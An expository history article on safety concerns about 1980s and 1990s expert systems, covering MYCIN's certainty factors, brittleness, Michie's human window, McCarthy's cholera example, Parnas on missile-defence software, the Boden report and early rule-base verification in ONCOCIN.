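# Safety concerns about expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s

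## Expert systems and the people who questioned their safety

An expert system is a computer program that does a specialist's task by applying an explicit store of that specialist's knowledge. From the 1970s onward, programmers wrote such systems to advise on infections, estimate the chance of finding mineral deposits, configure computers to customers' orders and trace faults in machinery. Expert systems are one kind of knowledge-based system, a program that keeps knowledge as explicit statements, separate from the procedure that uses it. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) uses a temperature converter to show how knowledge-based programs differ from conventional ones. A conventional program contains one instruction for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse. A knowledge-based program contains the single equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and a general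 reasoning component that can solve it in either direction.

Governments and companies spent a good deal on expert systems in the 1980s. Britain's Alvey programme cost £350 million, part of it for knowledge-based systems, and Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, traces much of the spending to alarm at Japan's Fifth Generation project. Most of the resulting programs were modest. A typical British one had fewer than a hundred rules, ran on a personal computer and diagnosed faults in one piece of equipment. But people were also proposing expert systems for hospitals, process plants, cockpits and the military. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, reported growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, about catastrophes whose causes nobody would be able to establish.

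### A small example

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, set the pattern for many later systems. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), two of its builders, gathered the project's experiments in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. The opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. In MYCIN the store of knowledge was chiefly a rule base, a set of if-then rules that came from specialists. The inference engine is the part that chooses and applies the rules to reach conclusions, and it contains no medicine at all. Three invented rules are enough to show how the parts work together:

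- Rule 1: if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then there is evidence (0.6) of meningitis.
- Rule 2: if bright light hurts the patient's eyes, then there is evidence (0.4) of meningitis.
- Rule 3: if there is evidence of meningitis, then advise a test of the spinal fluid.

Suppose the goal is to decide whether to advise the test. The engine looks for a rule that concludes something about the test and finds rule 3. Rule 3 needs evidence of meningitis, so meningitis becomes the new goal, and rules 1 and 2 both conclude something about it. No rule concludes anything about fever, necks or eyes, so the program prompts the physician for those facts. If the answer is yes each time, the engine applies rules 1 and 2, then rule 3, and prints its advice. This is backward chaining, and MYCIN mostly worked this way. An engine can also chain forward, starting from the facts it has and applying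 every rule they satisfy.

The program can then print the rules it used. Here it would show that rule 3 called for the test, that the fever and stiff neck were evidence of meningitis under rule 1, and that the pain in bright light was further evidence under rule 2. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both specialists and novices to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions in a similar way.

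MYCIN's explanations were limited, though. When a physician typed WHY in response to a question, the program showed the rule that needed the answer. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the program's internal translation of WHY as a request for the rule in which the goal appears and what that rule concludes about. A physician might instead want to know why a stiff neck should point to meningitis, to use the paper's example. MYCIN could not answer that because its rule base held the association without the reason for it.

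### Certainty factors

The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example are certainty factors, numbers attached to a rule or conclusion to express how strongly the evidence supports it. MYCIN's physicians talked of findings that "suggested" a conclusion, and the builders wanted a number that could carry such remarks through a chain of rules. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

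x + y(1 − x).

Combining 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second piece of evidence closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76. The total never passes 1.

The same formula can be written 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. But the findings a program combines may not be independent. A stiff neck and pain in bright light may both come from the same irritation around the brain, and if so the program counts one fact twice. Weak evidence also adds up quickly, since ten rules at 0.2 each bring the total to 0.89. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter in which MYCIN's builders reviewed the method, concedes that the total approaches 1 as rules are added, however small the separate factors are, but says this never became a serious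 problem for infectious disease.

A different flaw, in how MYCIN combined evidence, did cause wrong conclusions. Until about 1977 the program totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the first total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, and MYCIN disregarded any result that did not exceed 0.2. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula for mixed evidence, after which the same findings gave about 0.99. A physician reading the rules would not have found the fault, because it was in the arithmetic and every rule could have been medically sound.

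MYCIN's certainty factors had no single clear meaning. Some came from published statistics on disease, but most combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the harm of missing it. The builders gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills burned patients, so that the program would not overlook it. Anyone who read that factor as a probability would have been misled. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them.

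In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN depended on the exact certainty factors in its rules by rerunning ten cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. MYCIN therefore did not depend on finely tuned numbers. But its builders thought the treatments changed so little because a single drug acts against many organisms, so the result offered limited reassurance about using the method outside antibiotic treatment. Barclay Adams, who analysed the method in 1976, had already warned that it might serve other fields less well, and there would have been reason to doubt it even in MYCIN if the program had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. *The Certainty-Factor Model*,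 an encyclopedia article, reports that the method nonetheless became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

### Interview, prototype, correction

Knowledge engineering means drawing knowledge from specialists and writing it in a form a program can use. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford coined the term, adapting "epistemological engineering" from the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. The work began with interviews, in which the engineer learned enough about the subject to ask sensible questions. The engineer then built a prototype as soon as possible. Shortliffe kept the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline interested in MYCIN by quickly producing a working program that showed them the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting.

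After that the work followed a cycle, which *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter from the MYCIN project, describes in six steps. The specialist says which rules to add or change. The engineer changes them and reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken. If something has, the two discuss it and start again. Otherwise the specialist tries new cases until a problem appears, and then they also start again. They stop when a "substantial number of cases" has run without problems. Shadbolt describes the same practice across the industry, where it was called rapid prototyping and the cycle ended when the specialist was satisfied.

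Developers had good reason to work like this, because specialists find it easier to criticise a running program than to specify one in advance. MYCIN's builders held that nobody could define the necessary knowledge as one complete block. This method produces a rule base and a set of cases on which a specialist was satisfied with the program, but it need not produce any statement of what the program should do in untried cases. The specialist's approval then takes the place of a specification, although it is hard to test a program against approval.

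Specialists' accounts of their own reasoning are somewhat unreliable evidence. Rushby cites psychological work by Cooke and McDonald that found people often cannot report accurately on how they think, so a specialist may sincerely offer a rule that they don't follow. The engineer's choice of notation also affects the specialist's answers.

MYCIN's rules interacted more than its builders had hoped. The group began by assuming that a specialist could add a rule without looking at the other rules or at how the inference engine would use it, and had to qualify both assumptions. In February 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the group, wondered in a message to her colleagues whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of the existing rules. This was effectively a safety question, though it wasn't called one, and it came from inside the project years before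 most of the outside critics took an interest.

Two engineers, Green and Keyes, described how the lack of a specification affected quality control. Buyers often did not fully understand their own needs, some contracts omitted requirements as too constraining, and customers changed their minds as prototypes appeared, sometimes without anyone recording the change. Conventional checks then had nothing to compare the program with. Rushby quotes their summary of the deadlock over verification and validation (V&V), which begins, "nobody requires V&V of expert systems because nobody knows how to do it". Rushby worried that failures in systems already in use might go unnoticed because the users had no idea what the correct output should be. Almost any advice can look reasonable when it is given, and the error may come to light only at an autopsy or when a mechanic strips down the engine.

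### Terms for checking and for failure

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification and is free of internal faults. For conventional software, this means checking that the design implements all of the requirements and nothing else, and that the code does the same for the design. If an expert system has no specification, verifiers can only look for internal faults, such as two rules with the same conditions but opposite conclusions. Validation is checking that a system does the real task well enough for its purpose, usually by running it. Both are needed, because a rule base can pass every internal check and still give bad medical advice.

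Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when a case falls outside what the builders foresaw. Human specialists usually become less competent gradually as they near the limits of their field, and they tend to know where those limits are. A newborn with meningitis may have neither a stiff neck nor any way to complain about bright light. A program using the three invented rules would then find no evidence of the disease and give no sign that the case was unusual. Rushby uses "fragile" for a slightly different problem, in which two very similar inputs can produce wildly different outputs. This can happen when several rules apply at once and a minor detail of the input determines which one the engine tries first. Both problems make good results on test cases a poor guide to how the program will handle the next case.

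A decision aid advises a person, who then decides, while an autonomous system's conclusions take effect without a person deciding. Builders of advisory systems could cite this distinction when asked about risk, but Rushby was less sure that it held in practice. He reports, only as "folk lore", that people seldom use decision aids as aids. They either ignore the advice or rely on it completely, in which case the system is in effect autonomous, with a person to push the buttons.

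### Who raised the questions

Most of the critics came to expert systems from disciplines that already had their own ideas of failure, and they did not form a single movement.

John Rushby worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to establish what a program will do. He wrote his 1988 report for NASA's Langley Research Center, which was interested in "intelligent cockpit aids" for airliners, though none existed yet. He thought that without compelling evidence that such software was trustworthy, it would not, and should not, be used in many of the places where it could do good. He also proposed that builders write a minimum competency requirement, a precise statement of how badly a system is allowed to perform. Elsewhere in NASA, a group that included Chris Culbert, Gary Riley and Robert Savely was looking for verification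 procedures that ordinary project teams could follow. Both efforts were related to software safety, the study of programs that control dangerous processes. *Software safety* (1986), a survey of the field, still called it a relatively new research area.

John Fox built medical decision systems at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and later developed a theory of how a program might itself reason about hazards. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, chaired a working party that reported in 1989 on the benefits and risks of knowledge-based systems. Michie, who founded the British Computer Society's specialist group on expert systems in 1980, cared most that people be able to follow a machine's reasoning.

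Others focused on the people who used expert systems. Erik Hollnagel came from human reliability, the study of how and how often people make mistakes when running complex industrial plants. Emilie Roth and David Woods, human-factors researchers, studied what happens when a technician works with an expert system to solve a problem.

All of them worked outside what is now the mainstream of AI safety, though they belonged to the computing of their own day. They dealt with rules that somebody had written and that anybody could read one at a time, whereas present work mostly concerns models that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data. They worked in hospitals, aerospace, nuclear engineering and university departments, while present work is done largely in AI companies and specialist institutes. They were usually concerned about a wrong treatment or a missed fault. In 1989 Shadbolt predicted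 that neural networks would influence expert systems, and he remarked that it was virtually impossible to get an explanation of what such a network did.

The main dates are these:

- 1972–1974: the Stanford group starts MYCIN, and Shortliffe completes his dissertation on it.
- 1975–1976: Shortliffe and Buchanan publish the certainty-factor model, and Adams publishes his analysis of its assumptions.
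- 1979: van Melle describes EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without its medical knowledge. It becomes the model for the expert system "shell", a ready-made engine to which buyers add their own rules.
- 1980: Michie founds the British specialist group.
- 1984: Buchanan and Shortliffe publish their account of the MYCIN experiments.
- 1987: Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods publish a study of technicians working with an expert system.
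- 1988: Rushby reports to NASA.
- 1989: Boden's working party publishes its report, Hollnagel edits a book on the reliability of expert systems, and a BBC programme airs the dangers.
- 1990: Fox's editorial on safe expert systems appears.
- 2000: Fox and Subrata Das publish *Safe and Sound*, a book on AI in hazardous applications.

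## Public arguments about understanding, responsibility and autonomous action

Several of these critics argued from single examples and professional experience, without experiments. One good example is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, and careful reasoning can sometimes prove that nobody could have grounds for trusting a system, but neither shows how often the failure happens. This limit matters because the critics often moved quickly from "this can happen" to "nobody should build this".

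### Michie's endgame table

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated a chess program at a computing congress in Toronto. It played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for that ending, so he had the machine work out what to do in each of about four million possible positions (Michie, 1985, *Human Window on the World*). The machine worked backwards, from each position to the best move that could have led to it, and stored the answers in a table. To play, the program looked up the position on the board and made the move listed there.

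A chess teacher would explain this ending with ideas such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The table gives the right move but contains no such ideas, so a player cannot learn from it why the move is right. The program could be right every time and still teach an observer nothing that would help with the next position. Michie thought it lacked a conceptual interface, a term from the title of his *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980). He meant, roughly, a set of concepts that the machine and its users share, so that a person can follow a result and check it.

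A giant table is an extreme case. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to make one difficult classification of chess positions:

| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) | Time × memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through moves and replies | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Decision tree built by a program | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Ross Quinlan's program ID3 had built the decision tree, a series of questions about the position, from a sample of the table's entries. People are bad at long searches and at memorising huge tables. Michie's "human window" is the region in between, where a method needs little enough calculation and memory for a person to use it. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino later took this trade-off between calculation and memory as a hint of what a machine's representations would have to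 be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

The tree took about a twenty-seventh of the table's memory and ran slightly faster, but a small, fast tree may still be unreadable and so fall outside the window. In a thesis on chess endgames, Shapiro reviewed earlier attempts to derive rules from examples by computer and found that the rules had been opaque to users. To fix this, he broke a problem into parts and derived rules for each part from an expert's examples. The resulting rules classified the endgames correctly, and people could understand them.

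So comprehensible rules were possible, at least in chess, though they may have been less economical. Quinlan's best hand-written program for Michie's task was about 30 per cent less economical than the machine-made tree, and on a more complex problem the difference rose to 400 per cent. Two problems are too few to establish a trend, but if the difference generally grew with complexity, builders would have most reason to use machine-made rules on the problems that people find hardest to check.

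Michie thought this was dangerous outside chess. In 1982 he warned against letting the control rooms of nuclear power stations and air traffic centres become "polluted with uncomprehended descriptions" from their computers. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) predicted that systems outside the human window would become impossible to control. They expected this to be only frustrating in most uses, but thought it could cause a major crisis where computers ran military warning systems, power stations or financial networks. *The Importance of Explainability* (Ireson-Paine, 2024) reprints both passages. Danny Kopec and Michie also described the dangers of such a mismatch in a 1983 report to the European Community. In *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, Vlaanderen (1994) found that AI researchers had still paid the subject little attention.

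Chess is unusual because a person can trust the table without understanding it. The rules are complete, an expert can check the procedure that built the table, and the table covers every legal position of that ending. An operator in a control room has no comparable assurances, and following the computer's reasoning may be one of the few ways to catch its mistakes. Michie's demand is therefore more reasonable for reactors than for chess, which he used to illustrate it. The claim that people cannot control what they cannot follow was a prediction about the next decade's machines, and the chess results are not evidence for or against it.

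### McCarthy's cholera patient

MYCIN's rules were readable, so the worst of Michie's criticism did not apply to it. John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI research, thought it had a different deficiency. In his 1984 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, he argued that hardly any expert systems had the common sense of an ordinary person and that this made them brittle. Such programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no warning when they reached their limits.

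His example was a patient with cholera. If a physician told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

McCarthy traced the trouble to what MYCIN could represent. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It had no variable for patients either, because it never compared one patient with another. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, he added that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do, so nobody could ask it what harm might follow a dose of penicillin. In cholera, the intestine keeps losing fluid while the drug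 kills the bacteria, and McCarthy knew of no formalism that dealt properly with concurrent events. An engineer could have dealt with cholera by adding a rule about fluids, but the next disease of the same kind would have needed another rule.

MYCIN handled some unfamiliar cases more safely than others. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the Stanford group had finished the program, so a physician who typed in the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was irritating, but the physician at least knew to look elsewhere. MYCIN's response to cholera was less safe because the program accepted the name and printed advice that looked like all its other advice.

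McCarthy expected that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. He also accepted that MYCIN, used as its builders intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. This is consistent with his cholera example because a test made up of the infections MYCIN was built for would not include cholera. The example shows that MYCIN lacked a safeguard, but not how often it gave bad advice or whether physicians would have acted on such advice.

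When McCarthy asked specialists whether it was appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassette to doctors with microcomputers, they disagreed. Some thought it was, if somebody kept the program up to date with new drugs and diagnoses. Others said it was nowhere near usable except in experiments, because it could not recognize its own limitations. McCarthy half suspected that the second group underrated doctors, since programmers "always develop the idea that the users of their programs are idiots".

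In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member proposed that, for the patient's safety, at least two of the three parties (the program, the physician and the patient) needed common sense. If only the patient had any, the sensible course was to leave. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether the program needed some as well. The patient's safety then depends on the physician continuing to exercise judgement. Rushby's folklore about people who only push the buttons is weak evidence, but it suggests that this safeguard is unreliable.

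A year earlier, McCarthy had made the point more generally in a draft called *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983). He wrote that until programs had some common sense, a person would have to use their own to decide whether a program was usable in a given situation. Military planners were by then considering systems that would leave nobody time to make that decision.

### Software for a war that nobody could rehearse

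In October 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out a plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), for applying new computing technology to military problems. Rosenberg's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988) lists the plan's main projects as an autonomous land vehicle, an aid for pilots and a battle-management system for aircraft carriers. Part of DARPA's case was that commanders needed machines able to adapt when an enemy did something unanticipated. DARPA therefore wanted expert systems to perform well in the kind of situation where they were, in McCarthy's terms, brittle.

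Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote an assessment of the plan in 1984, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) also printed. All three were leading members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Ornstein, a co-founder, had begun his career on military projects, including a computerised air-defence network. According to Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, the group argued on technical grounds that nobody should develop the software for Strategic Computing or missile defence because it was likely to contain errors.

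The group argued internally about whether to object on moral grounds or on purely technical ones. An engineer could accept a technical objection without sharing the group's politics. But an objection to a weapon's unreliable software, unlike a moral objection to the weapon itself, would no longer apply if another programmer made the software reliable.

David Parnas developed the technical argument as fully as anyone. He was a software engineer with more than eight years' experience of programs for military aircraft and had not previously objected to defence work. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

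Parnas began by explaining why software is harder to trust than a bridge or a radio. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few conditions and use mathematics to cover those in between. A program has an enormous number of states, and its behaviour can jump from one to the next, so success on one input is poor evidence about a similar input. Programmers rely on trial and error, testing and releasing a program, then correcting it when users complain. He described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to fix programs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

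Missile defence would allow none of this. The program would have to tell targets from decoys, though nobody could know the flight characteristics of either until the battle. An attacker might knock out sensors and communication links, so the designers could not predict which parts of the system would still be working. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a fault. He had seen programs survive the loss of components, but only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent of each other, there was spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of those conditions. Mathematical proof could not solve the problem either, because a proof compares a program with a specification, and no reliable specification existed.

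In one essay, on artificial intelligence, Parnas distinguished AI as a set of problems, those that used to require human intelligence, from AI as a technique, in which programmers ask people for their rules of thumb and encode them. He admired some work on the problems but called the technique dangerous. Rules obtained from people turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and programmers added a new one whenever they met a case that the old ones missed. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote, and he trusted such programs less than badly structured conventional ones. He complained that every discussion of expert systems cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, and he had recently read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. Missile defence posed a simpler difficulty. There was no expert to interview, because nobody could reliably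 tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

In a letter dated 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that scientists who called missile defence software impossible to make reliable were "speaking beyond their competence". An official study had put the program at 6 to 10 million instructions. AT&T's telephone-switching software ran to 50 million lines and had 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for missile defence. According to McCarthy, it had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. He also argued that many programs handled emergencies too dangerous to stage as a test, and that engineers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate attacks more stressful than a real one.

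This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that size alone settles the matter, but a weaker one to Parnas, for whom size was one difficulty among several. Telephone engineers know what a call looks like, whereas an enemy could secretly design new decoys to defeat a missile defence. A simulated attack can be made as heavy as its designers want, but it can include only the decoys they have thought of.

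The two men were also arguing about slightly different claims. McCarthy denied that computer science gave any basis for predicting failure, while Parnas's central claim was that nobody could have confidence in success. Parnas told The New York Times (1985) that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Both could be right, because if there is no way to find out whether a system works, there may be no grounds for predicting that it will fail and none for relying on it. The lack of grounds for relying on it is what matters in deciding whether to base a country's defence on it. People had to judge this by argument, because the relevant measurement would have been a nuclear war.

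Jacky records in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, his notes on his own articles from these years, that nobody ever built the shield, so the prediction cannot be compared with an outcome. Parnas's argument applies beyond missile defence to the extent that other systems share its conditions. A hospital expert system handles similar cases every week, a physician can overrule it, and an engineer can soon correct it, so very little of the argument about untestable war applies to it. But his complaint about rules that accumulate by trial and error does apply, because MYCIN's builders and their successors worked that way.

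### The Boden report

The Council for Science and Society was a British charity that tried to start discussion of technologies before they became public controversies. Boden chaired its working party on knowledge-based systems, which included both AI researchers and lay people. Sherman, Sieghart, Bundy, Boden, Sharples, Cooley, Dawson, Hopson and Neuberger wrote *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989). The 76-page report explained how the systems worked, described applications in finance, law, education, health and the military, and discussed benefits, dangers and possible controls.

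The authors wrote the chapter on benefits and dangers in three roles, as a "believer", a "social critic" and a "disbeliever". The computer journalist David Tebbutt, in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (1988), traces the three types to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and had found these attitudes among AI researchers. Believers expected better justice, education and work, and more power for individuals. Social critics thought the systems might succeed technically and thereby reinforce existing power structures. The chapter's social critic also warned of people accepting advice uncritically, of threats to civil liberties and, most seriously, of military systems that made their own decisions. Disbelievers doubted that anyone could formalise enough human knowledge for the larger ambitions to succeed.

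The working party listed five ways in which a knowledge-based system can go wrong, which Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, paraphrases:

- The information in the system may be wrong.
- The rules for processing it may be unreliable.
- The system and the user may attach different meanings to the same term.
- The program may go awry when it receives an unexpected input.
- The people affected by the conclusions may not share the values on which the system rests.

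Engineers can look for the first two inside the program. The third and fourth are harder to find in a laboratory because they depend on who uses the program and what cases turn up. A program can have the fifth even if it meets its specification perfectly. MYCIN's extra weight for *Pseudomonas* was an example, a value judgement about how much unnecessary treatment was worth accepting to avoid missing a deadly infection. Most people would probably agree with it. A program that assesses claims for welfare benefits might include a judgement about whether it is worse to pay someone too much or too little, and the claimant and the department could easily disagree about that.

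The report's example from finance does not fit neatly under any of the five. In it, many firms let computers trade automatically, and all the programs try to sell when none is buying. The working party wrote that "the entire market would sink like a rock". The programs would also begin to detect trends that came from other programs' trades and had nothing to do with the economy. Each program could be working as its builders intended, with accurate data and sensible rules, and a firm that tested its own program on past prices would find no fault. The danger comes from the programs' combined behaviour, which no single firm can validate. The example is a thought experiment. The size of the danger depends on how similar the programs' rules were and how quickly human traders would step in, and nobody had measured either.

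Tebbutt took the report's worst case to be a system that controls equipment without human intervention, whether missiles, a power station or an unmanned battlefield vehicle. The authors recognised that people might want such systems because a person may not have time to take in the information when missiles are on their way or a reactor is close to meltdown. So the case for removing human judgement is strongest in some of the situations where a mistake would do most harm. They concluded, much as Parnas had, that because battlefield systems were complex and could not be tested realistically, nobody would know whether one worked "until it is too late".

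They were much more comfortable with systems that assisted a person, especially one who already knew the field. Tebbutt gives the example of an official helping someone through the regulations on benefits. The official remains responsible for what the claimant hears. This is central to the report's argument about responsibility, but it has to be true in practice as well as on paper, and Rosenberg worried about that. Bureaucracies already defended decisions by appealing to an infallible computer, and he thought expert systems would make the habit worse because people would take one formal version of a subject for the whole of it. Specialists who supply a rule may also never meet the people it harms. *Time*, in *Technology*, reports that Terry Winograd, another of the Palo Alto group, thought isolating experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions was perhaps the most "subtle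 and dangerous" result of expert systems as they then stood.

Fox, who cited the report in 1990 for its calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical work, translated responsibility into design requirements. If a decision led to an error, it had to be possible to find out why. A skilled supervisor should be able to examine the options considered, the data, the assumptions and the goals of the decision, and, where practical, override the system. These requirements are specific enough for an engineer to check, unlike a general call for responsibility. Experiments would be needed to show whether a supervisor would use the override in time.

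The working party ended with thirteen recommendations, including education (with knowledge-based systems taught in primary schools), the promotion of socially desirable applications, industry standards and codes of practice. The authors proposed legislation to prevent the public from being misled about the nature of expert systems offered to them. They also presented Blay Whitby's Code of Conduct for AI Practitioners, which put obligations on the people who build the systems, though a code alone gives an injured patient or claimant no remedy. Despite their warnings, they were "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications in their survey.

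### What the reviewers made of it

*Book reviews* (1990), in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, contains three assessments of the report, which disagree about what was missing. Richard Thomas of the University of Leeds thought the reassuring finding was justified on current knowledge, but he called that knowledge rather limited and said time would tell, as it had with asbestos and high-rise flats. The comparison is apt because a survey of existing uses can find only harms that have already occurred, and few of these systems had been in use for long. Thomas thought the report would have carried much more authority if it had been able to rule out safety-critical applications. He also wanted it to give more space to the disbeliever, whose arguments might have helped to show where the technology should stop.

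A complete exclusion would have been easy to state and would have spared regulators from judging each program, but it would also have ruled out systems that might save lives. Even Rosenberg, who was not an enthusiast, thought that nobody could object to an expert system for poisoning cases or for emergencies in places with no specialist. Choosing between the two positions would require knowing how such a system performs compared with the help otherwise available, and the report had no trials to draw on.

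Jim Hawkins, who worked at the technology centre of the industrial firm Johnson Matthey, complained that the report left out the harm of doing without the systems. Britain had already lost industrial competitiveness, which had led to continuing unemployment, and Hawkins expected matters to get worse if its firms failed to take up knowledge-based systems while their competitors did. He also pointed out that the report dealt mainly with "public" systems in health, education and law, although private ones inside companies would outnumber them by orders of magnitude. It is fair to count the harm of not adopting a technology, but Hawkins gave no estimate of it, so his objection was about as speculative as the warnings he wanted to balance.

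Hawkins also doubted that the military risks were unique to knowledge-based systems. In 1980 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had appealed to American military programmers not to use the language Ada in safety-critical software, because he thought it too complex to verify. The working party criticised military systems on essentially the same grounds. On this view, the remedy is better control of all safety-critical software, and special rules for AI would miss most of the problem.

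John Nicholls of Oxford thought the manner of expert systems set them apart. Designers made them seem natural and human, which made wrong answers more plausible. Their errors could also be errors of judgement like an expert's, which are much harder to spot than slips in arithmetic. Some systems displayed the chain of reasoning behind a result, but Nicholls expected that few users would be able to evaluate it, so the display would make the system seem more correct. He objected for similar reasons to the report's vocabulary, in which programs "reason", "explain" and even "contemplate", although the report had immediately called this a wishful list.

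Nicholls's objection challenges the basis of Michie's proposal, which was that a person who could follow the machine's reasoning would notice when it went wrong. Both men assumed that people would see the reasoning, but Nicholls expected most of them to see an orderly list of steps and feel reassured. Each view is plausible for some users. A physician who knows meningitis can judge a rule about stiff necks, but a claimant reading a printout about benefit regulations probably can't judge the rules in it. Experiments would be needed to settle who was right about ordinary users, and Roth, Bennett and Woods had already begun to observe technicians working with such a system.

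Nicholls found some of the recommendations too vague or impractical to adopt. Many of his fears would ease if builders heeded the warnings about control and presentation, but he suspected they would ignore those warnings in the rush to install new systems.

In the same pages, Jerome Ravetz reviewed *The Reliability of Expert Systems*, which Hollnagel edited in 1989. The book grew out of a day of talks in Copenhagen in May 1988 about how safe expert systems were to use. Many of the speakers and guests came from the firm Computer Resources International. Ravetz was struck by how fond the senior participants were of paradoxes, and quoted one contributor's description of what people ask of expert systems: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand". Taken literally, this means demanding perfection in a subject where nobody can say what perfect would be. Ravetz thought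 the rest of engineering shared the difficulty, since every branch combines theory with craft skills that its practitioners struggle to write down. Builders of expert systems would have to work out how much of the job they could give to formal methods and how much would remain craft.

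## Formal analysis of rule bases

Formal methods could at least be used to look for faults in an expert system's rules before anyone used the system. If-then rules resemble statements in logic closely enough that another program can search them for contradictions and gaps. This search can be done without patients or test cases, and it can begin without a specification, which expert systems seldom had.

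### A table of doses

After MYCIN, the Stanford group wrote ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at the university's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. A written protocol for each treatment specified the drugs, the tests and when to change a dose. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that most people in the field believe this program was the first verification tool for knowledge-based systems.

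Suwa and colleagues thought running test cases, as MYCIN's builders had done, could rarely guarantee a rule base free of faults, even after hundreds of runs. Testing could also be impractical early in development, because a new system might not run at all until its engineers had entered all the rules.

The checker began by sorting the rules into groups. Every rule in a group set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, the checker listed the conditions that the rules mentioned, made a table with a row for every combination of values, and entered the rules that applied in each row. One example dealt with the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules mentioned three conditions with two values each, so the table had eight rows:

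| Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | Cycle since heavy radiation | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | First | First | 80 | 250 mg per square metre of body surface |
| Low | First | First | 667 and 67 | Redundancy: both give the same reduced dose |
| Adequate | First | Other | Default only | Previous dose plus 50 mg |
| Low | First | Other | None | Missing rule |
| Adequate | Other | First | 82 | 250 mg or the previous dose, whichever is less |
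| Low | Other | First | 600 and 69 | Conflict: the doses differ |
| Adequate | Other | Other | Default only | Previous dose plus 50 mg |
| Low | Other | Other | None | Missing rule |

The conflict and both gaps concern patients with low blood counts, who need less of the drug. In the row with the conflict, rule 69 reduced the dose for the low counts and rule 600 did not. An engineer who tried the program only on patients with adequate counts would have found nothing wrong.

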